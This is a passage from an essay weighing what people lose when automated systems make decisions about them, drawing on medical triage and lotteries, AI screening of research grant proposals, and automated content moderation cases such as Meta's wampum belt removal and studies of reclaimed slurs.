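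### Lotteries and scores

Suppose two patients need the last ventilator and doctors expect both to do about equally well. Tossing a coin treats their claims as equal. Choosing the one who scores 41 over the one who scores 40 implies that a one-point difference is a good enough reason to let someone die. But if one patient would almost certainly recover and the other almost certainly wouldn't, tossing a coin looks like refusing to pay attention to either of them.

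Philosophers disagree about how often to use chance. Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, argues that decision-makers should usually give the resource to whoever has the strongest claim. Bond, Sandman and Gustavsson (2025), in *Using a lottery to resolve indeterminacy when allocating resources*, consider a lottery reasonable when nobody can say which claim to a rare-disease drug is stronger. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* argues for weighted lotteries over algorithms with cut-offs. A person just below an arbitrary cut-off has no chance, whereas a weighted lottery could give the two ventilator patients chances of, say, 51 and 49 per cent.

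The public is less fond of lotteries. In *Lottery or Triage*, Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025) asked 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 500 COVID-19 vaccines for 1,000 nurses. Half read that the clinic would draw names, and half that a committee of independent physicians would choose the nurses who would benefit most. On a scale from 0 to 100, average agreement was 37 for the lottery and 61 for the committee. Agreement was higher for the committee in every country, though agreement with the lottery ranged from 21 in Chile to 62 in India.

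A committee that picks the nurses at greatest risk should prevent more illness than a lottery, which is a good reason to prefer it whatever a lottery expresses. An earlier experiment with Dutch students, which Thomas and colleagues describe, comes closer to comparing methods with equal outcomes. The students imagined two patients who would die without the only available bed. Most said the two were equally deserving, but only 17 per cent chose to toss a coin, and the others picked a patient. They may have felt that a person facing death is owed a decision, even one with no reason behind it. They may also have had reasons they preferred not to state.

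A computer can draw names as fairly as a person can, so any respect that a lottery shows through equal chances could survive automation. Making sure that the winners receive what they won is harder. An American health system ran a lottery for a scarce COVID-19 antibody drug and gave better odds to people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods. According to *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody*, the weighting increased their chances of receiving the drug. But among the patients who won a dose, Black patients were less likely to get it.

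### Scoring rules in use

None of these medical cases shows an automated triage system dropping an expressive act that patients valued. Oregon's first list is the closest, because a formula produced it, but people designed the formula and withdrew its ranking before it took effect. The case against automated triage is therefore mostly an analogy with human rules.

The British liver scheme is the best place to look for direct evidence, because a calculation decides who is offered an organ. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the service has matched livers from dead donors to adults nationally instead of by region since 2018. Its Transplant Benefit Score estimates how much longer a patient would live over the next five years with a particular liver than without a transplant. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after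 transplants did not get worse.

The scheme also moved livers from younger patients to older ones. A 25-year-old could fairly complain that a five-year horizon ignores most of the life she stands to gain. A longer horizon would resolve her complaint, so it is about how poorly the score measures life-years, not about what the score expresses.

Transplant allocation may have lost some expressive value when doctors could no longer choose among patients they knew. Being chosen by one's own doctor may feel like loyalty, though the choice may also have depended on which doctor argued hardest. Patients still meet their transplant teams, and people still adjust the score. In May 2023, for example, NHS Blood and Transplant stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. Under its 2025 allocation policy, centres can still choose who receives some livers from child donors. The service monitors registrations,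 offers and transplants, but these data can't show whether patients felt abandoned to a score.

Ventilator protocols deliberately put distance between doctor and patient. In 2015, a New York state task force wrote guidelines for a flu pandemic under which a triage officer who wasn't treating the patients would score the condition of six organ systems. A lottery would decide between patients in the same priority group. New York didn't activate the guidelines in 2020, so they provide no evidence of how patients would have reacted.

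Such a separation could protect an expressive act. If someone else decides who gets the ventilator, the doctor at the bedside can remain entirely on her patient's side, and she never has to comfort a patient after deciding against him.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that machines should sometimes make tragic choices, in which two duties conflict and neither outweighs the other. Whoever makes such a choice fails someone, and doctors can feel guilty about it for years. Handing the choice to a machine could spare them. But a patient's family might want someone to feel that guilt. A doctor who still regrets a decision shows that the patient who died was more than the lower of two scores. Danaher also says that some machines would make the burden heavier, because their designers have to settle tragic choices in advance.

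Trying everything can also be unkind. *Harming patients by provision of intensive care treatment* points out that the only way to prevent every avoidable death would be to give every critically ill patient a trial of intensive care. Most of those with very poor chances would die anyway, after more invasive treatment than they might have wanted.

The AI triage tools in use in 2025 and 2026 mostly sort patients by urgency rather than choose who will live. TriageGO, a program in some American emergency departments, estimates a patient's risk of needing critical care and recommends a priority level, which the nurse can change. Smart Triage, in some English general practices, uses an online form to judge urgency and can offer an appointment without staff reading the form first. This removes the conversation with a receptionist that some patients find reassuring and others embarrassing. Evaluations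 of such tools tend to measure waiting times, admissions and missed emergencies, which wouldn't show whether patients had lost something of expressive value.

### The doctor on the screen

The clearest expressive complaint in medicine is about how a patient was given bad news, and involves no scoring. In March 2019 Ernest Quintana, who was 78, was in a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont, California, with failing lungs. A machine with a video screen rolled up to his bed, and a doctor on the screen told him that the hospital had no effective treatment left to offer. He died soon afterwards. His family was appalled that he had heard the news through a machine. Kaiser said that doctors had visited him in person before the video call, and that it regretted falling short of the family's expectations.

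A human doctor was speaking through the device, which news reports often called a robot, and no program had made the prognosis or decided the patient's treatment. The case is therefore poor evidence about automated triage but better evidence about whether a doctor's physical presence matters, because nobody claimed that the news was wrong or that a doctor in the room could have saved him.

Quintana was also hard of hearing, and his granddaughter had to repeat what the doctor said. A better speaker would have fixed that practical problem, but it probably would not have satisfied the family. One of his daughters said that a video call was fine for ordinary news, but that a human being should come in person to tell someone he is dying. Dislike of an unfamiliar machine would not explain that distinction.

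## Research and humanities grants: being read by a person

In the summer of 2026, a network of British cybersecurity researchers called CRANE offered about £580,000 for small research projects. It then used an AI tool to reject half of the proposals before any person had read them, as Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported on 25 September. Academics expressed dismay, and some of the criticism fell on UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds the network. Ten days later, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026), CRANE promised to review every application again.

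Applying took some work. A proposal for one of the largest grants, £50,000, could run to 4,000 words, and applicants also needed a costing and a signed letter from their institution. In its call for proposals, CRANE (2026) said that members of the network would review the applications. It warned that it might use AI "in initial assessment", but said that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that a panel would make the final ranking decisions. The suggested research topics included how to keep meaningful human control when people work with AI.

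A rejected applicant could suspect that the tool had turned down her proposal while letting worse ones through. That complaint is about accuracy, and it would fail if human reviewers came to the same decision. She could also say that the warning had led her to expect AI to help the reviewers, not to reject her, and that nobody was accountable for an automated review. A clearer notice and a named official would address most of these last two objections.

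Even if CRANE had done all this and the rejection was correct, the applicant might still think that someone should have read her proposal. Reading its 4,000 words would take about twenty minutes, the same length as Owen's interview, and she had probably spent days writing them. Her claim is weaker if a program wrote the proposal for her, which CRANE's rules allowed as long as she took responsibility for the content.

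Times Higher Education described the reaction as a backlash against "non-human review", but people can object to non-human review because they expect it to be bad as well as because they want a person to read the applications. A new review by people answers both complaints, so CRANE's change of course doesn't show which one mattered more.

In the United States, applicants for National Science Foundation graduate fellowships had a similar grievance. *Graduate Students’ NSF Fellowship Applications Are Being Returned Without Review* (Gardner, 2026) quotes a protest letter that asked why the agency was rejecting eligible applications without review and warned of damage to the scientific workforce. These complaints about wrongful exclusion and its results would apply equally whether a careless official or a program had rejected the applications.

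### How closely a model agrees with reviewers

Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, tested six AI models on 2,267 applications to two British research councils. They asked each model for several scores per application, varying the wording of the request, and averaged them. They compared each model's ranking with the reviewers' using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

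The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had a mean correlation of only 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores, but the reviewers hardly agreed with one another either. Members of the funding panels, who scored the shortlisted proposals later, agreed much more.

| Mean rank correlation | With an individual reviewer | With an individual panel member |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Another person in the same role | 0.24 | 0.38 |

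The panel members had seen the reviewers' scores and comments, which the model had not, so some of their agreement may come from sharing that information.

If the only purpose of review is accuracy, these figures are a fairly good argument for replacing some reviewers. Suppose reviewers' disagreements are random errors around a shared opinion. The average of two reviewers' scores would then correlate at about 0.62 with that opinion. Adding a third reviewer would raise the correlation to 0.70, and adding the model instead would raise it to 0.66. A funder could reasonably decide that the difference is too small to justify taking up a busy professor's afternoon.

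Letting the model reject half of the proposals by itself is much riskier. If the model's and reviewers' scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.26, nearly a third of the proposals in the reviewers' top tenth would fall in the model's bottom half, compared with half if proposals were rejected at random. CRANE's tool may have been better or worse than Gemma. The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" also uses models to identify weak proposals, but people quickly check the rejections.

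Human reviewers could also lose their advantage in accuracy. Thelwall and colleagues could use only small and medium-sized models that ran inside UKRI's secure computer system, and the models received only two sections of each application. A stronger model with the full application might well agree with reviewers as closely as reviewers agree with one another. An applicant who wanted only an accurate decision would then have no reason to ask for a human reader.

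She might not even have a reason to want the program to read everything. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), Sandström and Thelwall tested models on 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. Gemma produced the best result, a correlation of 0.33 with expert scores, when it was given only the titles and summaries. With the full texts, the correlation fell to 0.24. The sample is small, so the difference may be due to chance. But if it held up, a funder interested only in accuracy should have its program ignore most of what applicants wrote. Many applicants would probably find that insulting, even if they could not show that it had harmed them.

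Thelwall and colleagues do not want models to replace experts entirely, for two reasons that concern the quality of research. They argue that people may be more open than models to proposals about new problems, and that researchers might start writing for the program instead of for experts. They would consider letting AI decide alone on grants so small that expert review would cost too much relative to the award. CRANE's smallest grants, worth £10,000, might qualify.

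### What the ERC and UKRI want people to do

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds research across Europe, has stricter rules. Its *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (March 2026) tells reviewers not to upload proposals to online AI tools, because that would disclose them to a third party. It also forbids reviewers to delegate the evaluation. This second rule applies even if the AI tool runs on the reviewer's own computer and discloses nothing, so confidentiality can't be the reason for it.

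The rule could be meant to protect the quality of reviews. The ERC says that a reviewer who relies on a summary can't evaluate the work as the applicant described it, and a summary may leave out what makes a proposal good. But the rule also stops a reviewer who has read the whole proposal and written a review from asking a program whether the review misses anything important, which would probably catch some oversights. The ERC considers deciding what is important to be part of the evaluator's judgment.

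That comes closest to valuing human judgment for its own sake. But the ERC may simply fear that reviewers would defer to the program's list, and it doesn't mention respect for applicants.

One possible explanation for the rule is that judge and judged should be able to change places. This argument was weak for Marta's savings limit, but it is stronger here because assessing a research proposal takes a lot of judgment, and the reviewers are researchers who need grants themselves. CRANE allowed its reviewers to apply in the same round, as long as they avoided conflicts of interest. If what matters is being judged by a colleague, an administrator who has never done research can't provide that any more than a program can.

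UKRI announced eight changes to its system on 10 September 2026. It wants to cut grant processing times by at least half by 2031. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications have risen by more than 80 per cent in seven years while the number of grants has halved. On those figures, an application's chance of success has fallen by more than 70 per cent. AI probably contributes by making applications easier to write. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reported that applications to 12 funders around the world rose by an average of 57 per cent between 2022 and 2025.

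The day before CRANE was due to tell applicants its results, UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, promised to keep "expert human judgement at the heart of every decision". But one of the eight measures tests letting UKRI's own staff reject applications before experts see them, and another is a trial comparing what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made. Even perfect agreement in that trial would not show whether applicants lose anything when nobody reads their work.

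The other reasons UKRI gives are mostly about speed, workload and confidence in its decisions. It plans interviews for some higher-risk awards, but to verify applications rather than to give applicants a hearing. It will also make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. Colleagues still read the proposals under this system, and the applicants who create the reviewing work share it.

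The ERC's approach also has a drawback, because reviewers have limited time. In 2026 the ERC announced restrictions on resubmitting rejected proposals, then readjusted the rules after protests. The Association of ERC Grantees' *On the pressures facing the evaluation of ERC grant proposals* (2026) welcomed the readjustment. A funder that insists on human readers may have to stop some people from applying, and those people get no more attention than if a program had rejected them.

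### The cancelled humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is an American federal agency that pays for books, archives, documentaries and similar projects. In April 2025, the Trump administration ended more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. The facts come largely from the federal judge's decision in the case, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026).

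Applications to the NEH normally go through expert panels, staff and an advisory council before the chair decides. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting unit, selected the grants to cancel. Neither had any experience awarding grants or judging work in the humanities.

NEH staff had already rated grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. Fox gave ChatGPT the short descriptions of the grants that staff had marked as unconnected. Without defining DEI, he asked whether each grant related "at all to DEI" and requested a yes or no with a reason in under 120 characters. ChatGPT's answer was yes for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses and for a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had not looked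 at any of the applications.

ChatGPT picked only some of the cancelled grants. According to the plaintiffs' brief, American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings to list 1,057 supposed DEI grants. He and Cavanaugh then turned to roughly 400 other grants from the Biden years, and spared only about 40 grants overall. The cancellation notices all used much the same wording, and none explained why that particular grant was cancelled. Fox typed in the signature of the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who had recommended keeping many of the grants.

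In May 2026, McMahon ruled that the terminations were unlawful because they violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and because Congress had not given DOGE the authority to make them. The plaintiffs had also argued that ending grants in bulk without considering each one was arbitrary. That argument comes closest to a complaint about not being read, but McMahon did not base the ruling on it.

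All three objections would still apply if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application in full and cancelled the same grants for the same reasons, so the ruling is not a precedent for a right to a human reader. Grantees also suffered material losses. The philosopher Katalin Balog said her grant required her to take leave from her teaching job, and the grant then stopped partway through the year.

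Still, the case involves more than money. In a passage quoted by the Miami Herald, McMahon wrote that what mattered to DOGE was that a grant "concerned a 'minority group'". On Anderson and Pildes's view, a state that accepts this as a reason for cancelling a grant expresses contempt for the group, much as the Dutch tax authority did when it treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. A state that read the grants more closely but cancelled them for the same reason would express the same contempt.

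To see what a proper reading might have added, suppose Congress had lawfully cut the budget and the same grants had to end. The scholars would have lost the same money, but they could still object to a letter signed in the name of an official who had wanted to keep their grants, because the signature misled them about who had made the decision. A plain notice from DOGE would have been more honest. It is harder to say whether they were also owed an individual explanation. In their brief, the plaintiffs describe a federal grant as an "imprimatur" as well as financial support, and a scholar who has received a public mark of esteem might reasonably want to know why the government has withdrawn it.

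### Drawing names

Some funders leave part of the decision to chance, usually by drawing lots among the proposals that reviewers consider good enough. They hope to save time, reduce bias and avoid pretending that experts can tell nearly equal proposals apart.

Small differences in scores can have large effects. Trattner and LaRosa's *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (2026) describes a 2018 study of early-career researchers in the Netherlands whose review scores were nearly identical but fell on either side of the funding line. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers were less likely to apply again.

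A lottery would not remove the advantage of winning, but it might discourage the losers less, because they would know that they had been unlucky and that nobody had judged their work inferior. For the same reason, Scanlon wanted chance or a stranger to decide whether his friend got the job. The winners, however, would get a weaker sign of esteem from a lucky draw than from a panel's choice. There is little evidence for either effect.

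There is better evidence on whether applicants accept lotteries. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unusual ideas. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020), Liu and colleagues surveyed the scheme's applicants, and 126 of the 325 they contacted replied. Sixty-three per cent approved of the lottery for these grants and 25 per cent did not. For other kinds of grant, 40 per cent were in favour and 37 per cent against. Winners were more supportive, and people who disliked the idea may not have applied.

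Several respondents said they supported a lottery if the funder had first removed ineligible proposals and funded outstanding ones, so that those left were truly equal. That condition could reflect a wish for accuracy, since a draw among equals does no harm, or a wish to have someone read the proposal before a draw decides. In CRANE's procedure, by contrast, a program removed half of the proposals before people judged the rest. A survey could separate the two wishes by asking applicants to compare a lottery after human screening with a lottery after equally accurate screening by a program.

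### Whether peer review is a costly ceremony

Reviewers agree so little that peer review can look like one of the ceremonies organisation theorists describe. A stack of expert reviews, like Feldman and March's thick file, may make a funder's decision look sound. In 2012, Fogelholm and colleagues found that even panel discussion did not make reviews of medical research proposals more reliable.

The ceremony of applying also takes up a lot of researchers' time. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) reports that Britain's science minister, Chris McDonald, has called funding competitions a "value-destroying activity". *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert et al., 2013) estimated that Australian researchers had spent 550 working years on 3,727 applications to a single medical funding round, and about a fifth of the applications succeeded. In *Jubilee for Dysfunctional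 Institutions*, the social scientist Kevin Munger complains of "dozens of hours of brutally tedious work for nothing" on a proposal that went out of date before he could resubmit it, and a sympathetic reader would not have saved him that time.

Low agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that their reviews are useless. Two reviewers may disagree because one knows the method and the other knows the subject, and the panel may need to hear from both. Writing a proposal can also improve a project, and reviewers' comments can help even when the proposal is rejected.

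Peer review may also have symbolic value because it stands for the idea that researchers govern their own field. Thelwall and colleagues point out that UKRI designs the competitions but largely leaves the outcome to academics. If models replaced the reviewers, responsibility would pass to the funder, and researchers could see that as a loss of standing even if the same people got the money. But the value of self-government to a community doesn't imply that every applicant has a claim to be read by a person, and outsiders may see the arrangement as a club that shares out public money among its members.

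Most of the time spent on grant proposals goes into writing them. In the Australian study, a new application took an average of 38 working days to prepare, while a reviewer might need a few hours to read it. A funder that automates the reading saves only those few hours per reviewer and leaves applicants with the same amount of work. A lottery doesn't necessarily reduce that work either, since most of the New Zealand applicants said it had not changed how long they spent on their applications. Asking for two pages instead of twenty would save much more time and make it easier for a person to read every proposal.

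## Content moderation: removal of memorial, ceremonial and reclaimed speech

A funder that lets a program reject proposals gives up its own act of reading them. A social media platform can also remove other people's expressive acts. It may take down a memorial for quoting the killers, or a greeting between friends for containing a word that strangers use as an insult.

Platforms use both software and staff to enforce their rules. Software now makes most of the decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024). The Board is an independent body that reviews decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In 2026 the digital rights group EFF called automated moderation "the new norm".

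### How a post becomes a score

A classifier is a program that sorts posts into categories, such as hate speech and everything else, usually by giving each post a score. The platform then chooses thresholds. For example, it might delete posts that score above 0.9, send those between 0.6 and 0.9 to a human reviewer and leave the rest alone. Lowering the deletion threshold to 0.7 would remove more abuse but also more harmless posts. In 2023, Meta temporarily lowered its thresholds for posts from Israel and Gaza, and the Oversight Board found that this led Meta to remove a great deal of permitted material about the conflict.

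Meta's systems also factor in how serious a violation would be and how far a post is likely to spread. If a post has a 30 per cent chance of being hate speech and 100,000 people will probably see it, leaving it up means an expected 30,000 views of hate speech. A post that is definitely an insult but has only 1,000 viewers would account for 1,000 violating views, so it makes sense to check the doubtful post first. But a moving memorial can also attract 100,000 viewers, and it may be checked early for the same reason if the system flags it as possible hate speech.

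Classifiers have particular trouble with quotations. Someone who writes "a man on the bus told my mother that immigrants are vermin" is only mentioning an insult, but the offensive words are the same as in a post that uses it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, collected 1,826 pairs, each containing a hateful or false statement and a reply that challenged it. On average, a reply repeated more than three consecutive words of the statement.

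In the study, GPT-4, one of the best models at the time, classified about 9 per cent of replies to hate speech as hate speech. Across hate speech and misinformation together, it wrongly flagged 16 per cent of replies when it had mistaken the mention of words for their use, and 5 per cent when it had not. Instructions that explained the distinction reduced the errors. These rates are dated, but newer models still have to handle replies that share wording with the posts they answer.

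### The wampum belt

In August 2021 an Indigenous artist posted a picture on Facebook of a wampum belt, a North American Indigenous art form in which woven shells record stories and agreements. The belt commemorated the children of a former residential school in Kamloops, British Columbia, where a First Nation had announced the discovery of unmarked graves that May. Canada had sent at least 150,000 Indigenous children to such schools, often by force. The artist called the work "Kill the Indian/Save the Man", a phrase from the army officer who founded the first federal boarding school for Indigenous children in the United States. The post's text explained the images, apologised for any pain to survivors and said the artist's "sole purpose is to bring awareness to this horrific story".

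According to the Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* decision (2021), two classifiers picked out the picture the day after the artist posted it. One analysed the content and gave a low confidence score for a rule violation. The other predicted that many people would see the post. Meta's system therefore sent it to a human reviewer, who removed it the same day. More than 4,000 people had viewed it and none had reported it. The artist appealed, and a second reviewer also decided that it was hate speech.

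The artist then took the case to the Board. After the Board selected it, Meta called the removal an "enforcement error" and restored the post on 27 August. But Meta didn't tell the artist until 30 September, two days after the Board asked to see the notification.

Software selected the post, but two people in turn judged it to be hate speech. Meta's rules allowed users to quote hate speech to condemn it. Under its internal guidance, however, reviewers had to remove hate speech if the user's intent was unclear, and even a clear statement of intent would not always be enough to keep a post up. The Board knew of no guidance on judging intent in art.

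Meta's reviewers didn't record their reasons, so nobody established why they were wrong. The Board worried that they had too little time or training. It also noted that both worked in the Asia-Pacific region and might have known little about the history of Indigenous peoples in North America. Meta replied that a reviewer didn't need to know that history, since the artist had stated the post's purpose.

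Two wrong reviews of the same post may both be careless mistakes rather than a sign of bad guidance. If reviewers independently make such mistakes 5 per cent of the time, two of them will both misjudge one post in 400, which would be a very large number of posts on Facebook. The appeal was also a poor safeguard. To avoid biasing the second reviewer, Meta didn't tell them that someone had contested an earlier decision.

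Meta could not say how often it made this kind of mistake. It measured the accuracy of its hate speech enforcement as a whole, and its reviewers didn't record when they left a post up because it condemned hate speech. If 20 of 1,000 flagged posts quote hate speech to condemn it and the other 980 are hate speech, a reviewer who removes all 1,000 is 98 per cent accurate. Meta's rules protected memorials, but it didn't measure that protection separately, so the protection could fail almost completely with little effect on the overall accuracy score.

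Removing the post was a clear error, and restoring it corrected most of that error. The accusation of hate speech is a separate matter. The Board called it "an affront to their dignity" to tell people raising awareness of atrocities that their posts are hate speech. Suppose Meta's rules had banned the phrase even in memorials, so that the removal was correct. Meta could then have removed the picture and told the artist that Facebook did not allow those words in any context, without accusing the artist of the hatred that the work condemned.

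One case can't show how often platforms remove memorials. It is also poor evidence about prayers and funeral notices, since most don't quote threats.

### The cartoon in the bank

Software can also remove a post without assessing what it means. Meta keeps banks of images that its reviewers have already judged, and its software looks for copies. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Colombian user posted a cartoon version of the national police crest showing three officers beating a person lying on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software deleted it because a reviewer had mistakenly put the image in a bank meant for criminal organisations. Meta said two reviewers had to agree before an image went into that kind of bank. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal but cited its rule against inciting violence instead.

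According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), 215 users appealed against removals of the same cartoon, and 210 of them won. The successful appeals helped to trigger an alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, and Meta removed it only after the Board selected the case. Meta said in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it had begun testing a "hygiene sweep" that would use appeals to find such mistakes.

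The appeals process worked very well for those 210 people, with a success rate of 98 per cent. But each reviewer had to decide only whether to restore one user's post, and nobody had to ask why so many people were appealing about the same picture. Appeals can therefore be fair to individual users without the organisation learning from them.

The removals were errors that a better bank would have prevented. They also silenced a protest, though perhaps nobody at Meta disagreed with it. A government censor who deleted the cartoon would have expressed hostility to criticism of the police. Meta's delay is better evidence of neglect, since the company had already received an internal alert that something was wrong.

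### Words that depend on who says them

A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the targeted group have adopted as a term of pride or affection. The same sentence can be friendly from one person and abusive from another, so a program given only the sentence may lack the most important fact about it, which is who said it.

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues inserted different slurs into 109 templates based on tweets by non-binary people. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged about 15 per cent of the resulting posts harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur targeted, and 82 per cent harmful if the author did not.

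The researchers then tested three language models, including GPT-3.5, and two toxicity classifiers. When a model flagged posts by members of the group, the annotators considered at most 40 per cent of them harmful, even when the researchers had told the model who the author was and given it worked examples. These models are long out of date.

The more recent *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) looked at Perspective API, a Google tool that scores the toxicity of text. In the study, 21 people judged 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, LGBTQ people or women. Each annotator belonged to the group targeted by the slurs they judged, and said whether they would want a moderation model to report each post if its author belonged to that group and if its author did not.

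For posts containing the slur against Black people, the average gap between Perspective's score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported was 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not. In effect, the tool scored every post as if an outsider had written it. It never scored a post with that word below 0.40. For the anti-gay slur the two gaps were almost equal, and for the slur against women the gap was slightly smaller for insiders. Some mistakes had nothing to do with reclamation, such as the high score for a post about smoking twenty cigarettes at once, which used the British slang word for them.

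The annotators also disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.33 or lower on every question, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two of them gave opposite labels to a post about wanting "a lemonade moment", because one thought it alluded to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. The sample was small and came from networks of AI researchers, but the disagreement still makes it hard to settle the matter by asking "the community". A model can match the majority and still remove a post that many members of the group would have welcomed.

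### Newer models

Many websites rent their moderation from a large technology company. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five such services in 2024 (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). The table shows the services' errors on two collections of posts, each half hateful and half harmless. The hate was mostly implied in the first collection and mostly explicit in the second.

| Service in 2024 | Implied hate: harmless posts flagged | Implied hate: hateful posts missed | Explicit hate: harmless posts flagged | Explicit hate: hateful posts missed |
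|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 52% | 44% | 20% |
| Google | 39% | 36% | 77% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 16% | 64% | 61% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 33% | 41% | 9% |
| Perspective | 1% | 75% | 42% | 21% |

The services relied heavily on words such as "gay" and "Jews", so they missed a lot of hatred that avoided such words and flagged a lot of harmless posts that contained them. Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of these false alarms. For each service, counter-speech made up 6 to 9 per cent of the sample and reclaimed language at most 10 per cent. Neutral or descriptive statements that named a group were a bigger problem. Most of the false alarms were therefore ordinary speech rather than speech with a special symbolic or expressive role.

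*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2026 competition in which 19 teams built programs to recognise reclaimed LGBTQ slurs in social media posts. The organisers scored the programs by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on reclaimed and other posts and equals 1 if there are no mistakes. The best scores were 0.90 in Italian, 0.78 in Spanish and 0.64 in English.

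The English score is worse than it looks because only 147 of the 1,711 English posts contained reclaimed slurs, so a program that never detected one would still have scored about 0.48. The Italian score may also be inflated, because some Italian words in the data were almost always reclaimed and others almost never. A program could score well by learning which words were which, without taking the speaker into account.

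The winning English entry used Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small language model. Much more capable models have appeared since, so a platform might now exceed 0.64. But a better model can't fully make up for missing facts or for disagreement among the annotators whose judgments it has to match. Their agreement was 0.60 for Italian but only 0.16 for English.

Some teams gave their programs the author's profile to supply the missing fact. More than half of the entries that the organisers could compare did worse with the profile, partly because many profiles contained only uninformative descriptions such as "Music lover". One team trained a model to estimate whether an author was LGBTQ. That might protect some friendly posts from removal, but it would give users a new reason to object, because the platform would be guessing their sexuality to judge their jokes. In some countries the guess could be dangerous.

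Meta began using language models more widely in moderation after January 2025. They give a second opinion on enforcement decisions, mainly for posts that other systems have flagged for removal. A model that can follow the artist's explanation of the wampum belt might well have kept the post from being removed. But language models can also be biased. PsyPost's *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies, new study reveals* reports that several language models required more hostile wording to classify a post as hate speech when it concerned some groups than others. If a platform knew this and did nothing, the people insulted in the posts it left up could reasonably take its inaction as disregard.

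### What the platform tells people

A platform also expresses something when it explains a removal, hears an appeal or admits a mistake. In the wampum case, the artist's picture was back on Facebook for 34 days before Meta told them. Telling them sooner would have let them share the picture again, and it would also have withdrawn the accusation sooner. Meta's message didn't mention that the artist's appeal to the Board had led to the restoration. The omission did the artist no material harm, but it failed to credit them for getting the decision reversed.

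An automated message can withdraw an accusation. If it says that the artist quoted a hateful phrase to condemn it, and that Meta was wrong to call this hate speech, it corrects the record even if a language model wrote it seconds after the decision. An apology is harder to automate because it is supposed to express regret. If nobody at the company knows about the artist's post, "we are deeply sorry" only imitates an apology.

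In a 2019 study of 32 million Reddit posts, the computer scientists Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert found that explaining removals was associated with lower odds of later removals. The association was no stronger for explanations from human moderators than for those from bots. The study was observational, so the communities that explained their decisions may have differed in other ways. It also measured whether people followed the rules, which they might do without feeling respected.

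In the German experiment with official notices, a human signature added little once the notice explained the individual case. If the same is true of moderation, explaining what was wrong with a post could help users more than adding a moderator's name. But the readers in that experiment were judging other people's applications, not the removal of something they had made.

On the Oversight Board's recommendation, Meta let users say in an appeal why they had posted something. In February 2024 it received more than seven million appeals against removals for hate speech, and eight in ten of those appealing gave a reason. Of these, one in five said they had meant to raise awareness and one in three said they were joking. Most presumably wanted their posts back, and some may have picked the reason they thought most likely to work. The figures are therefore better evidence that users want appeals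 than that they want to be heard, though research on procedural justice has found that people value being heard even when it can't change the result.

Meta also warns people before they publish something that may break its rules, so that they can reconsider or edit it before the company treats them as offenders. Over 12 weeks in 2023, more than 100 million pieces of content triggered these warnings. Software can give these warnings better than staff, who could never read every draft in time.

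Software removed a video about a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and rejected the appeal, and no person saw either decision. EFF recommends that human moderators decide all appeals, but the wampum belt case shows that human review doesn't guarantee a careful reading.

### The case for automation and removal

If each of the seven million hate speech appeals in a month took two minutes to review, Meta would need about 1,460 full-time reviewers for those appeals alone. If each person got twenty minutes, as Owen did, it would need about 14,600. Meanwhile, abuse waiting for a reviewer would stay online.

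Human review can also harm the reviewers. Hartmann and colleagues cite research on outsourced moderators who earn as little as $1.80 an hour and suffer severe mental health problems from what they see. If a platform has people review every memorial, they must also review the threats and videos of killings that arrive in the same queue. Software that removes the most obvious abuse could spare reviewers some of this and leave them more time for doubtful cases. EFF accepts that automation can relieve moderators, but points out that the people who train the software face similar material.

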